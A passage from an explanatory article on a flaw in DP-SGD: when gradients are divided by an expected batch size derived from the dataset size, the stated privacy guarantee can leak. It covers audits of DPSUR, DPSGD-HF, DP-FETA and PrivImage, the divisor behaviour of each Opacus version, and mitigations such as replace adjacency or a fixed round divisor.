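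Keeping the batch secret helps much more when the noisy sum is divided by the actual batch size. The result can't reveal more than the noisy sum and the batch size, since anyone with those two numbers could compute it. With 100,000 records and q = 0.01, the batch size has a standard deviation of about 31, and Alice would raise it by one in only 1% of rounds. The success rates in the table therefore apply to an observer who knows the rest of the batch. These rates still matter for the stated ε because the usual guarantee for the noisy sum holds even against such an observer.

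### Audits on four and five records

Wang and colleagues also audited single training rounds of four published methods. DPSUR divides by the actual batch size. DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage divide by the expected batch size according to their papers, so the audit ran them with a version of Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, that does this. The models had between 26,010 and about 1.5 million parameters. The data came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but each test compared a four-record dataset with a five-record dataset.

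All four methods leaked more than the guarantee for the noisy sum allows. The excess was larger for the three that used the expected batch size, which is unsurprising with so few records. Going from four records to five lowers the noise level by 20%, and with 26,010 parameters this change alone gives an average privacy loss of more than 1,000.

Wang and colleagues chose these conditions to make a leak easy to find. Their test takes far more computation on larger datasets, and they set σ = 10 because heavy noise makes the stated guarantee look strong without reducing the leak from the divisor. The audits confirm that real code has the flaw, but they provide little evidence about its size in ordinary training, which uses many more than four records.

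For the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images, Wang and colleagues calculated theoretical limits instead. DPSUR, with a sampling rate of 0.7, stayed close to its stated guarantee. The other three methods gave noticeably weaker guarantees than they claimed, although the effect in a single round is small in absolute terms. For PrivImage's 1.5 million parameters, n/N² is about 0.0004. An observer would guess correctly about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50.01% under the stated guarantee at q = 0.005 and σ = 10. Over 200 rounds, the leak from the divisor would raise this to about 58%.

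### The Opacus versions

Wang and colleagues traced how Opacus chooses its divisor when it draws records independently and averages the gradients, which is the default:

| Opacus version | Divisor |
|---|---|
| 0.12 and 0.13 | Actual batch size |
| 0.14 and 0.15 | Expected batch size |
| 1.0 to 1.5.4 | Expected batch size, rounded down |

Because the divisor is rounded down, adding a record usually leaves it unchanged. At q = 0.005, it changes for only one dataset size in 200, but then it rises by a whole unit, as when going from 140,199 records to 140,200 raises it from 700 to 701. For a model with 1.5 million parameters, the average privacy loss from this change is about 3 in one round, and an observer who knows the other gradients and the batch could tell which of the two datasets was used about 89% of the time. The guarantee has to cover this pair too, even though the other 199 sizes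 are safe.

Opacus users had reported a related problem in 2023. On a small dataset, the library's stated ε was about 1.2, but an audit measured about 2.5. The two figures agreed on large datasets, but the audit there used outputs with few entries, which make a small change in the noise level hard to detect. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* found the problem still unpatched in 2026 and describes it as a violation for small datasets. Neither that paper nor the one by Wang and colleagues reports an explanation from the Opacus maintainers.

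### Which training runs have this problem?

Dividing by a fixed public number is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, however many parameters the model has. It has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. In their analysis of Opacus, Wang and colleagues accept that the usual guarantee applies when rounding gives both neighbouring datasets the same divisor.

The finding therefore applies to add-or-remove guarantees for programs that calculate the divisor from the private records. Under replace or zero-out guarantees, such as VaultGemma's, the expected batch size is the same for both neighbouring datasets. Opacus users can also set the library to sum the gradients instead of averaging them, which skips the division.

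Dividing by the expected batch size can reveal only the number of records in the dataset. Many curators publish that number anyway, so for them the division reveals nothing new. But they should then state their guarantee under replace or zero-out adjacency, neither of which protects the number of records.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* recommends that libraries ask users to supply the dataset size, or release a noisy version of it and include that release in the total privacy loss. A curator who wants to keep the exact size private can also choose a round number in advance. With roughly 60,000 records and a sampling rate of 0.01, the program could divide by 600 in every round, whether the true count is 59,000 or 61,000. The error would change the size of each training step by less than 2%.
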